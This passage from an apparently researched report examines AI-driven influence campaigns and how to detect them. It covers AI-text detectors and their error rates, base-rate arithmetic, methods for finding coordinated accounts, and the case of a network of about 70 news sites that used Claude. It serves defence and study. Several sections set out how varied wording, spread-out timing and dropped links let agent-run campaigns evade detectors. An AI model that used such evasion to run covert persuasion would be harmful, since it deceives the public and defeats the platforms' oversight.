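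These experiments give some evidence that several AI voices in agreement can influence people more than one can, but little evidence that the effect keeps growing as more are added. No group had more than five AI advisers or speakers, so the results cannot show how much thousands of accounts would influence people.

### Faster adaptation

A single model can already adapt to the person it is talking to. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) is suitable for measuring the effect of this because it has some people talk with a chatbot and others read a one-off statement written by a model. In the British experiments, a conversation with a single model was about 3 points more persuasive than a short message, though some of that gain may come from longer exposure.

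A team of agents may deceive better than one model because it can compare reactions across many accounts. The existing evidence comes from simulations. In a simulation by Orlando and colleagues, agents that regularly reviewed their performance together earned slightly more re-shares, but their audience consisted of language models. IO Factory did not measure its manager's contribution separately.

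Operators need an audience to learn from reactions to their messages, and most known campaigns did not have one. Suppose that 1% of viewers engage with one message and 1.2% with another. The operator needs about 43,000 views of each message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 1% and 2%, about 2,300 views of each are enough. More agents can test more messages, but they do not reduce the number of views each test needs. These tests also measure engagement, and the message that gets more engagement may not be the one that changes more minds.

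### The missing experiment

The studies above do not compare a team with an equally well-resourced single model on what human readers come to believe. An experiment could do this by varying the source of the text and the number of voices separately:

| Source of the text | One account posts everything | Five accounts share the same posts |
|---|---|---|
| One strong model working alone | Group A | Group B |
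| A team of agents using the same model and budget | Group C | Group D |

Researchers would assign readers to the groups at random. Within each row, only the account names would differ. Comparing A and B with C and D would measure the effect of teamwork on the text, and comparing A and C with B and D would measure the effect of apparent agreement. A control group would read unrelated posts. If the team used only true statements, another group should read an ordinary selection of true posts on the same subject. Hu and colleagues did not test this condition.

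With equal budgets, the team and the single model would spend the same amount on all the text they read and write, including hidden reasoning. At the prices assumed earlier, an article that agents review three times costs 36 cents and a single draft costs about 4 cents, so the single model could write eight drafts and still have enough money left to read them all and choose the best. The researchers should put as much effort into its instructions as into the team's. Both systems would also need to write about many different claims so that one unusually good article couldn't decide the result.

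The sample would have to be far larger than in most of the studies above. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point advantage for the team's text would require about 3,100 people across the four groups. Testing whether extra voices help the team's text more than the single model's would require about 12,500, if that difference were also 2 points.

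Readers in an experiment should not know which accounts are AI, since covert campaigns hide this. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), participants in a 25-person network read their neighbours' statements without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Researchers could use a similar network to test whether people pass on a false belief. They would have to use claims that do little harm and correct them afterwards.

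Testing adaptation would need a second stage in which both systems see the same reactions from one group of readers, revise their posts, and try them on new readers. If the team's posts improved more than the single model's, the team would be better at learning from the same information.

A field test would be more realistic but harder to justify, because users would be reading deceptive posts without having consented. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this problem by giving Reddit users a harmless award. The study randomly assigned 2,442 posts and comments to receive an award from an apparent person, an award from an obvious bot, or no award. The awards did not make people more active, and one type of message from the bot seemed to make them slightly less active. Each user heard from only one account,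 which offered no argument, so the result does not show how people would respond to a group.

The result of the missing experiment would affect which defences deserve the most effort. If five accounts persuade readers more than one account does with the same words, removing linked accounts would make a campaign's remaining posts less persuasive, even when every post is true. If only the quality of the text matters, removing them would reduce only the campaign's reach.

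## Testing whether a text was written by a machine

Investigators often start with the text, because anyone can paste a post into a detector without access to accounts or logs. They also need no help from the model's developer, unlike with tests for watermarks. The best detectors now make very few mistakes on long English articles, but they are less accurate on short posts, other languages and edited text. Correctly identifying a text as machine-written doesn't show that it is deceptive, because machines now write a great deal of honest text too.

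### What each kind of detector measures

A software detector gives each text a score and flags it as machine-written if the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of machine-written texts that it fails to flag. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but increases misses.

**Trained classifiers** are neural networks that have learned from many examples of human and machine text. They score each new text from 0 to 1, with higher scores for texts that more closely resemble the machine examples. Emi and Spero (2024), of Pangram Labs, reduced false positives by finding human texts that their classifier wrongly flagged, having a model write a counterpart to each, and retraining the classifier on the pairs. Pangram splits documents longer than 400 words into segments, classifies each one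 separately and combines the results, according to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026). A result of "60% AI" can therefore describe how much of a document looks machine-written rather than the chance that a machine wrote it.

A detector's raw score isn't the probability that a machine wrote the text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) looked for the threshold that best separated human from machine text in each genre. For Pangram, it was about 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so a score of 0.5 would flag a review as machine-written but not a novel.

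**Predictability tests.** These use a language model to measure how expected each word is. The model calculates the probability of each token given the text before it, and the simplest test averages the logarithms:

*score = (1/n) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)*

Machine text tends to score higher, because models mostly choose likely words. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, by Janga and Zhan (2026), passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words) averaged −3.46 if a person wrote them and −3.00 if a machine did, so a typical token had about a 1 in 32 chance in the human text and a 1 in 20 chance in the machine text. Scores within each group varied by about as much as this gap, so many human passages looked more predictable than many machine ones.

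Binoculars, a more refined test, divides a text's unpredictability by the level expected based on a pair of related language models. This helps correct for subjects on which text is hard to predict whoever writes it. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Neither this ratio nor unpredictability alone means much until a tester has scored texts known to be human and used those scores to set a threshold.

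In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models a single text and asked them to estimate, from 0 to 1, how much of it AI had produced, and to give reasons. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged whether a human or AI wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so with 94%. An investigator can check the reasons, but a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

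People who often use language models are much better at recognising machine-written text than people who don't. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired five people who often used models for writing. Each read 300 articles, half of them machine-written, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Four people without that experience read 60 of the articles. They labelled 57% of the machine-written articles as machine-written, but also 52% of the human-written ones, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

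The experienced readers noticed particular overused words, formulaic structure and a lack of originality, while the others often took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. A single experienced reader can still fail badly. One of the five identified only 17% of the articles written by OpenAI's o1-Pro, which came out during the study. Readers earned $2 per article, so a panel of five costs $10 per article, which is affordable for a few disputed articles but not for a million posts.

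### Error rates in recent tests

Results from before 2025 are mostly out of date. The 2024 survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* reported that people could hardly distinguish human from machine text. Much early research used a free classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. When Jabarian and Imas tested a classifier of that kind at a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 95% of human passages as machine-written.

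**Long English articles.** Desai and colleagues' main test used 36,427 documents averaging about 750 words. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones. Among 9,687 English documents written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One co-author works for Pangram Labs, but a separate test by the research group Epoch AI gave similar results. Epoch tested three commercial detectors, as they stood in June 2026, on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%). All three caught nearly all the machine text produced by a basic request. When the models imitated a particular writer, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For imitations of scientific writing, the detectors missed between 24% and 29%.

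False positives can be more common on real websites than on test sets. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a free version of Pangram on web pages from before 2022, when almost no page contained machine text. They had set its threshold for a 1% false positive rate, but it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 such pages, so an investigator needs to know which version produced a result.

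**Short posts.** A predictability score is an average, so it is much noisier over ten tokens than over 200. Janga and Zhan compared passages from Wikipedia, news and product reviews with text from two small open-weight models. For the two middle columns below, they set a separate threshold at each length so that about 5% of human passages would be flagged. The last column shows the result of using a threshold set on 200-token passages at every length.

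| Length in tokens | Machine text caught, simple average | Machine text caught, Binoculars | Human text flagged by Binoculars with the 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 11% | 29% |
| 50 | 10% | 22% | 17% |
| 100 | 21% | 29% | 19% |
| 200 | 36% | 59% | 7% |

At ten tokens, the simple average was no better than flagging 5% of posts at random.

Commercial detectors do much better on short texts. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, Pangram missed about 2% of machine text and wrongly flagged about 1% of human text on passages of under 50 words, while GPTZero missed about 9% and wrongly flagged about 2%. The researchers chose their main thresholds using the same texts they tested on, which tends to make every detector look more accurate than it is. GPTZero objects that they read the wrong field of its output, and reports 99.5% accuracy in its own rerun of the benchmark.

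However, reviews by an unmodified model are easier to detect than posts by a model customised for social media. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested political posts on 11 subjects, such as Brexit and abortion. People wrote half the posts, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPTZero classified 94.5% of posts correctly when an unmodified GPT-4o wrote the other half, but only 49% when a customised GPT-4o did. No ready-made detector exceeded 61% on any customised model. Ordinary readers were right 61% of the time with the unmodified model and 54% with the customised one. The models that wrote the posts date from 2024, and two of the four ready-made detectors are older, so newer detectors may do better. For now, a negative result on a short post is very weak evidence that a person wrote it.

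**Other languages.** On one multilingual benchmark, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of non-English machine text, its free version 36% and Binoculars 15%. The machine text came from 2023 models, so these figures may not hold for current ones. Detectors can do worse on less common languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh and found that one free detector flagged 81% of human passages and tended to score human text as more machine-like than machine text. Pangram's documentation also lists AI translations as outside its scope, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026). This is a serious gap for investigators because a network may publish in many languages, as LKM's did in about 20.

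Detectors are less accurate on edited text. After Jabarian and Imas put machine text through a commercial rewriting tool, GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres, though Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. Human text that a model has polished is also difficult to detect. The best general-purpose models in Desai and colleagues' sample identified 77–81% of texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose, compared with 96–99% of fully machine-written texts. Part of this shortfall comes from how the benchmark defined AI prose, which included some texts in which a model had changed only about 2% of the words.

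Some detectors have a "mixed" label for text that seems partly human and partly AI-written. The error rate for this label should be measured separately. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely mislabeled these essays as "AI", but false positives rose sharply when the researchers also counted "mixed" as AI.

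### How many flags are right

A detector with a low false positive rate can still make many false accusations when campaign posts are rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 (1%) are machine-written posts from a campaign and the other 990,000 were written by people. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of machine text.

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.1% |
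|---|---|---|
| Campaign posts flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 9,900 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 48% | 90% |

The result depends just as much on what share of the posts comes from the campaign. If that share were only 0.1%, 47% of the better detector's flags would be correct.

Small tests cannot show which column applies. Two detectors made no errors on 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test, but their actual false positive rates could still be about 0.6%. At that rate, only 60% of the flags in the example would be correct. An investigator therefore needs to test a detector on thousands of human texts of the same length, language and kind as the suspect posts. Raising the threshold to reach a false positive rate of 0.1% would usually also make the detector catch fewer campaign posts.

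### Pooling posts from one account

Some posts are impossible to classify alone, because a person and a machine could both easily have written them. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) puts this limit in mathematical terms. The best possible test compares how probable a text is under human writing with how probable it is under machine writing. If both sources are equally common, its error rate is

*½ × (1 − TV)*

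where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if the two sources produce identical text to 1 if they have no text in common. A two-word reply leaves TV close to 0. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that, provided the sources differ at all, TV approaches 1 as independent samples accumulate.

One way to pool is to join the posts into a longer text. *PILOT* (2025) describes a social media tool that does this for each author, because Binoculars needs at least 64 tokens and most posts are shorter. Janga and Zhan calculate how many tokens a predictability test needs:

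*n = (1/ρ) × ((a × σ_human + b × σ_machine) / gap)²*

The gap is the difference between the average scores of machine and human tokens, and each σ is the spread of one group's scores around their average. The numbers *a* and *b* depend on the error rates the tester will accept, and ρ is the share of tokens that count as independent evidence. Suppose the gap is a quarter of each σ and the tester wants to catch 80% of machine text with a 1% false positive rate. If every token were independent, 161 tokens would be enough. But neighbouring words depend on one another, and with ρ at 0.54 the tester needs 298. Halving the gap would quadruple either number.

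Another way is to count how many of an account's posts are flagged. *Who Said That?* (2023) treated a user of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu as an AI if more than three of ten answers carried the site's "suspected AI" label. Counting can make a weak detector much more accurate. Suppose that a detector flags only 30% of machine posts and 5% of human ones, and that its errors are independent. Checking 50 posts per account and suspecting any account with nine or more flags would catch 98% of machine accounts and wrongly suspect only 0.08% of human ones.

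A detector's errors on one person's posts are often not independent, because a person whose style triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again. Suppose that the detector flags 5% of honest writers' posts on average, but 2% of those writers have a style that it flags 30% of the time. The nine-flag rule would then wrongly catch nearly all of that 2%, which is 25 times the earlier figure. Checking more posts would not help, because these writers' posts would still be flagged at the same rate as a machine's.

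Some evidence suggests that errors cluster in this way. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives clustered within websites, probably because of page templates. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran an old GPT-2 detector on 300-word Reddit extracts. It flagged 1.7% of extracts from forums for autistic people and 1.2% from general forums. They used one post per person, so the study shows that error rates differ between groups of writers, but not how often errors recur for one writer.

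An investigator can check whether a detector is responding to a person's writing style by running it on posts the person wrote before 2022. If it flags those too, it is probably responding to style. This check fails for new accounts, and for bought accounts whose older posts were written by someone else.

A second detector adds more evidence if it works differently from the first. Visokay and colleagues found that only 0.3% of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022 were flagged by both Binoculars and the free Pangram classifier, about what chance would produce if the two detectors' errors were unrelated. The free and commercial versions of Pangram tended to miss the same machine-written texts, so agreement between them should count for less.

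### Machine-written text and deception

In the base-rate example, people wrote every innocent post. That is no longer realistic, because people use models to translate, correct their grammar, write advertisements or save time. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, 24% of web pages, and 33% of English-only pages, contained text that AI had written or edited. The share among social media posts may differ.

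Suppose honest people used AI to write 20% of the 990,000 innocent posts. Even a perfect detector of AI text would then flag 198,000 innocent posts along with the campaign's 10,000, so fewer than 5% of the flagged posts would come from the campaign. Better detectors cannot solve this problem, because every flagged post would in fact have been written with AI.

Machine authorship doesn't show that posts are coordinated, since thousands of unrelated people use the same few models. Posts written by people can also be deceptive, like those the Internet Research Agency's employees wrote by hand in 2016.

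### Uses in an investigation

A detector is most useful for deciding what to examine first. If a platform has 100,000 suspicious accounts, pooled scores can help it choose a few hundred for people to investigate. Because a false positive then wastes an investigator's time rather than closing an innocent person's account, the threshold can be looser than it would be for a penalty.

Detectors can also estimate how much of a large collection is machine-written, even when they are unreliable about single items. If the error rates are known, the correction is:

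*true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share caught − false positive rate)*

If a detector that catches 90% of machine text with a 1% false positive rate flags 5% of a collection, the true share of machine text is about 4.5%. *Beyond speculation* (2025) used detectors on collections of fact-checked posts and found a higher share of machine text among posts rated "false" than among posts with most other ratings. This comparison does not show that any particular machine-written post was false.

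Tracking the share of a news site's articles flagged as machine-written can be more informative than measuring it once. If the share jumps from almost nothing to most articles within a week, the site probably changed how it produced them, and its older articles provide a comparison in the same house style. DC Weekly, a site with ties to Russia, made such a change in September 2023. Investigators can compare the date of a jump with the dates of payments, staff changes or new domains, although an honest newsroom that adopts AI would produce the same pattern.

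A detector may suggest which company's model wrote a text, and so which company might have logs. In Desai and colleagues' tests on stories, news and opinion pieces, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right developer for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35% of texts from eight other developers' models. It attributed nearly all the texts from two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. An attribution to Claude gives an investigator a reason to ask Anthropic for logs, but the operator may have used an open-weight model that left no logs with any company.

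## Finding accounts and sites that act together

Coordination detection compares accounts to look for behaviour too similar to be independent. Unlike a text detector, which examines one text or account at a time, it can find a campaign in which no single account looks suspicious. It also works whether people or machines wrote the posts. A match doesn't show that the accounts are fake or deceptive, because fans, protesters and colleagues also act together.

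### The procedure

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a procedure that many later methods follow. One of their case studies covered tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria that disinformation campaigns had targeted. These are the steps, with the choices they made in that study:

1. Choose a behaviour that a campaign would probably produce, such as sharing the same links, re-sharing the same posts, posting at the same moments or publishing posts with nearly the same meaning. The researchers chose re-shares.
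2. Represent each account as a vector, which is a list of numbers with one entry for every item that anyone shared. They left out accounts with fewer than ten re-shares, which offer too little evidence.
3. Compute how similar each pair of vectors is.
4. Draw a tie between two accounts only if they are improbably similar. They kept the strongest 0.5% of ties.
5. Find the clusters of accounts that the remaining ties join together.
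6. Read the posts in each cluster by hand.

The researchers found one cluster that re-shared attacks on the White Helmets and another that re-shared messages supporting them. The calculation did not distinguish between the two clusters, so the researchers had to read the posts to tell them apart.

Steps 4 and 5 need judgement too. A rule such as "keep the strongest 0.5%" returns ties between accounts even if the data contain no campaign. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) describes how to search for cut-offs that leave densely connected groups, assuming that most members of a campaign resemble one another. A sparse cluster may not be a single campaign, because one popular tool can link unrelated groups. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) compared the apps that campaign accounts used to post on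 Twitter. A Turkish group and a Russian group had no direct overlap, but they ended up in the same cluster because both included users of Hootsuite, a commercial scheduling service.

### Weighted vectors and text embeddings

If half the accounts on a platform shared a link, it is poor evidence that two of them work together. Many methods therefore give popular items less weight, using a formula called TF-IDF:

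*weight = times the account shared the item × log(all accounts / accounts that shared the item)*

They then compare two accounts by cosine similarity:

*similarity = Σ(a × b) / (√Σa² × √Σb²)*

Here *a* and *b* are the two accounts' weights for the same item, and the sums run over all items. The result is 0 if the accounts shared none of the same items and 1 if they shared the same items in the same proportions.

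Suppose two accounts on a platform of 100,000 accounts each shared 20 different links once each, and five of the links were the same. Without weights, their similarity is 5/20, or 0.25. With weights, a link that 50,000 accounts shared counts for 0.69, and a link that only ten accounts shared counts for 9.2. The similarity then falls to 0.002 if the five links they have in common are popular and the rest are rare, and rises to 0.98 if those five are rare and the rest are popular.

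The same comparison can be made between the meanings of posts. A language model can convert a post into a text embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Two posts can then score close to 1 without sharing a phrase, and a multilingual model can match an English post with its Russian translation. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) describes grouping tweets whose similarity exceeded 0.82. No cut-off suits every subject, because independent posts about the same event will resemble one another.

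### How often chance produces a match

Suppose that 10,000 links are in circulation and two accounts each share 20 of them, chosen independently and at random. The expected number in common is 20 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.04. The probability of having five or more in common is:

*P = Σ C(20, k) × C(9,980, 20 − k) / C(10,000, 20), for k from 5 to 20*

*C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The answer is about 3 in 10 billion.

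If an investigator already suspected these two accounts, such an overlap would be very strong evidence that they did not choose their links independently. The evidence is much weaker if the investigator found the pair by searching. Among 100,000 accounts there are 5 billion pairs, so one or two of them would share five links by chance. Requiring six links would reduce the expected number of chance pairs to about 0.005. The right threshold therefore depends on how many pairs the investigator compared.

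The calculation also assumes that all links are equally likely to be shared, but they never are. Suppose each account takes ten of its 20 links from the week's 100 biggest stories and the other ten from the remaining 9,900. The expected overlap is still only about one link, but the probability of five or more rises to about 1 in 1,300. Nearly 4 million of the 5 billion pairs would then match without any coordination.

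TF-IDF reduces this problem but doesn't give the probability that two accounts are this similar by chance. Pacheco and colleagues suggested estimating it by shuffling the data, and Pote and colleagues did so. They reassigned items among accounts 1,000 times, keeping each account's level of activity and each item's popularity the same. They counted how often a pair was at least as similar in the shuffled data as in the real data, and corrected for the number of pairs tested. A thousand shuffles are too few to distinguish a rare coincidence from an almost impossible one, which matters when there are billions of pairs. Shuffling also ignores shared interests. Two supporters of the same football club will share more of the same links than the shuffled data predict, because neither picks from everything on the platform.

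Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, account for popularity and timing together. Each time two accounts use the same item, the tie between them grows by:

*e^(−β × time gap) / (n − 1)*

Here, *n* is the number of accounts that used the item, and β sets how quickly the evidence weakens as the gap grows. When two accounts use a hashtag at the same moment, this adds 0.5 to their tie if only three accounts used it in total, and 0.0001 if 10,001 did.

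### What newer methods score

Researchers often report one of two scores, AUC or F1. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen campaign account above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign with the share of the campaign's accounts that the method flagged, and its maximum is also 1, or 100%.

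Many newer methods combine several behaviours, because a campaign may leave traces in only some of them. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) describes merging the networks for different behaviours and then keeping the most central accounts instead of the strongest ties. Iannucci and colleagues keep a separate network layer for each behaviour, so that heavy irrelevant activity in one layer can't hide coordination in another. Pote and colleagues score each account by the largest number of behaviours that tie it to any single other account.

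*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2026) combines posting times with signals that a language model extracts from the text to find accounts that differ from the majority. *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media* (Ding and Han, 2026) looks for causal influence between accounts as well as correlation. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) models how each Reddit user chooses between actions such as starting a thread, replying and waiting, and ignores the wording of posts.

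| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* | Twitter campaigns from several countries | Keeping central accounts raised F1 by 0.17 and AUC by 0.11 on average |
| Iannucci and colleagues | 26 labelled Twitter campaigns, 20 methods | Best average rank (3.12) for finding clusters useful to an analyst |
| Pote and colleagues | 26 labelled Twitter campaigns | Median AUC of 0.64, or 0.56 without data on posting apps |
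| Liu and colleagues | Five real operations | Better than the methods they compared it with |
| Ding and Han | Twitter, Reddit and bot-detection data | F1 of 87.3% |
| Schneider and colleagues | 99 Russian accounts among 12,064 Reddit users | F1, averaged over both groups, of 94.9%, against 91.2% for text embeddings |

The gap between 0.64 and 94.9% comes partly from how the methods were tested. Schneider and colleagues trained their classifier on some of the Russian accounts and tested it on others from the same operation. Pote and colleagues used no labelled examples, which is closer to what someone looking for a new campaign faces. Their result suggests that general-purpose detection can still be only modestly better than guessing.

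Complicated methods don't always perform best. In the comparison by Iannucci and colleagues, a simpler method that links accounts that mention the same users at about the same time had an average rank of 3.38, close behind their own method, and came first when they averaged the ranks over all six measures. Methods that relied on a single behaviour often failed when a campaign didn't use it. For example, counting shared retweets failed to detect the Iranian campaigns.

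Detection also needs signals other than similar meaning. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) reports that, in tests on one Chinese and one Iranian campaign, the performance of methods based only on similar meaning levelled off well below that of a method that tracked changes in behaviour over time.

Combining several types of behaviour can widen a search for coordinated accounts without independently confirming the matches. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes merging five networks, based on retweets, hashtags, links, wording and images. This produced 11 clusters containing 542 accounts, or 1.1% of the 49,333 accounts with any measured similarity. No pair of accounts coordinated through more than one behaviour, so requiring two matching behaviours would have excluded every pair.

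Rare campaigns are especially hard to find. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, group accounts with similar characteristics and narratives. Across five campaigns, their method scored 76 to 580 times as high as a naive baseline on a measure that heavily penalises false alarms. These multiples are hard to interpret without the baseline score, since a score 100 times as high as 0.001 is still only 0.1.

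### The network of about 70 news sites

Anthropic traced a network of roughly 70 false news sites to LKM Company, the French advertising agency. The network would have been hard to find by looking for sites with the same opinions, because its sites took different political sides, apparently according to who was paying. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the material and spread it.

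Besides giving stories opposite slants, the operators used Claude to add politics to stories that had none and to move stories into unrelated regions without their original context. A search for copied text misses these rewrites, but they keep much of the source story, so comparing embeddings might link them to it.

The clearest sign of coordination was that the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes on 11 September 2025. Many X accounts shared the links at the same time. The table groups the clues by type and gives a possible innocent explanation for each.

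| Clue | Kind | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Almost identical articles | Text | The sites used the same agency report |
| Publication within three minutes | Timing | Each site publishes agency reports automatically |
| Most commenting accounts created in June and July 2025 | Timing | Many people joined X in those months |
| Domains registered from France within ten weeks | Timing and infrastructure | A publisher openly launched a group of sites |
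| All the sites behind one hosting deployment | Infrastructure | A web developer served many separate clients |
| One Claude account producing articles in a fixed format | Model provider's logs | A contractor wrote for many separate clients |

Anthropic used the shared hosting to connect the sites to a single operator account. The sites shared one deployment, meaning that the same customer account had put them online, and Anthropic published the deployment's identifier so that others could check it. This is stronger evidence than a shared hosting company, which thousands of unrelated sites may have in common. Several innocent explanations also fail when the evidence is considered together, because an honest publisher might launch 70 sites in ten weeks but would have no reason to invent the reporters, hide the common ownership and run hundreds of false commenters.

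Anthropic found the account during an investigation into influence operations in the region, and it could see the instructions that produced the articles. Those instructions are not public, so an outsider would have had to start with two similar articles, compare their publication times, and then check domain records and hosting. Much of that evidence is public.

The evidence links the sites to the company more firmly than to any customer. Anthropic describes a heavy focus on the Democratic Republic of Congo, but the 318 articles about the country made up less than 4% of the known output. Those articles typically supported the country's government. Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned them and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

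### When agents vary wording and timing

Schroeder and colleagues, in the *Science* article, expect varied slang and posting rhythms to defeat detectors that look for accounts acting in step. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested this with simulated campaigns. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Without posting anything to Telegram, they added groups of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, with posts written by a language model, to their copy of the data. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, and usually four more that pushed a fictional story.

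| What the detector compares | AUC when the campaign leaves this trace | AUC when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53, after rewording |
| Posting in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54, with posts spread over six hours |
| Shared links | 1.00 | No better than chance, without links |
| Similar words | 0.86–0.93, for reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80, for vague stories without such names |
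| Similar meaning | 1.00, at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94, for vague stories at one post a day |

Comparing the meaning of posts worked on all the campaigns with four posts a day, including those that mixed Russian and English. The last row makes the quieter campaigns look easier to find than they were. The detector ranked their channels above most genuine ones, but the channels at the top of the list were mostly genuine ones that closely resembled one another. An analyst who checked the ten highest-ranked channels would have found at most one campaign channel.

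Even the perfect scores may be too optimistic. The same model wrote all the invented channels' ordinary posts from the same day's headlines, mostly from Russian state outlets. These posts may have been similar enough to reveal the group regardless of the story it was pushing. Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that these posts may be less varied than a real channel's. Adding invented channels that published only ordinary posts would have shown how much of the score depended on the campaign posts.

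Other signals can survive changes in wording:

- **The message itself.** To make a view look widely held, a campaign has to repeat it. Fewer repetitions make the campaign harder to find but also reduce how many people see it. A search covering months might recover some quiet campaigns that a two-week test misses.
- **Patterns of action.** The Russian accounts that Schneider and colleagues studied posted again within a minute 25% of the time, compared with 13% for ordinary users. From an account's first three actions alone, their simplest model scored 91.4%, against 74.2% for text embeddings. It still scored 90.9% after they replaced 40% of the actions with random ones.
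- **Infrastructure.** Twitter used to record which app had sent each tweet. Pote and colleagues found 12 Russian accounts that used five apps to retweet real newspapers alongside fake local news accounts. Activity on four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours.

Patterns of action may be less useful for detecting agents than these scores suggest. Most of the Russian accounts on Reddit started threads or commented on them and hardly ever replied to other people. People ran that operation between 2015 and 2018, when every reply took someone's time. An agent can reply continuously, and one that deliberately imitates an ordinary user is a harder test for a detector than random noise.

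App records could also connect groups that had no accounts in common. Two such groups of Internet Research Agency accounts spread the 2014 hoax about the Louisiana chemical plant. They used custom apps called "masss post4" and "masss post5", which suggests that one team built both apps.

Matching names can be misleading, though. Pote and colleagues also found 48 apps named "erased" followed by a number, in campaigns associated with 12 countries or regions, and inferred that the operators had rented the same service. Twitter may instead have given the apps that label after deleting them, in which case the shared name would not be evidence of a connection. The researchers could not check because the apps are no longer accessible.

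There is less evidence about accounts that agents run from start to finish. Pote and colleagues cite a network of Twitter bots that was managed through ChatGPT and took part in cryptocurrency scams. Finding one such network doesn't show how many others a method would miss. Antonakaki and Ioannidis cite a simulation called BotSim, in which detectors trained on older bots were less accurate against bots that used language models. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, campaign agents converged on the same posts, and a standard comparison of re-shares could measure that convergence. None of these studies tested detectors on a labelled set of accounts that autonomous agents had run on a real platform.

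Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where a language model wrote the posts of most ordinary channels too. For 20 official and state-media channels, they replayed real messages instead. All the detectors failed. The AUC of the detector based on similar meaning fell to about 0.6, mainly because the typical simulated channel resembled its neighbours about 40 times as strongly as a real one did. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than before, which diluted the signal. Real platforms are unlikely to become so uniform, because a single model wrote all the simulation's posts except the replayed ones. But as honest users write more of their posts with the same few models, campaigns may stand out less.

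### Genuine movements and other false alarms

People who support a cause often coordinate openly, agreeing on a hashtag, copying a suggested message and posting it on the same day. Even without an organiser, viral trends and memes can align what people share, as *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes. A news site's "share" button can also lead thousands of strangers to post an identical sentence.

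Pacheco and colleagues' results include a case of this kind. On 22 October 2018, the largest cluster with matching hashtag sequences contained 404 accounts. They had posted through "Backfire Trump", an app that tweeted at the president on a user's behalf after each death from gun violence. The accounts were coordinated, and some of the app's claims didn't match independent records. But if the accounts' owners had knowingly signed up to campaign for gun control, they were real people taking part in a protest.

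Comparing posts by meaning also produces false alarms, mainly among specialists. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), r/CredibleDefense, a small Reddit community about military affairs, had an unusually high similarity score because its members use the same technical vocabulary, not because they coordinate.

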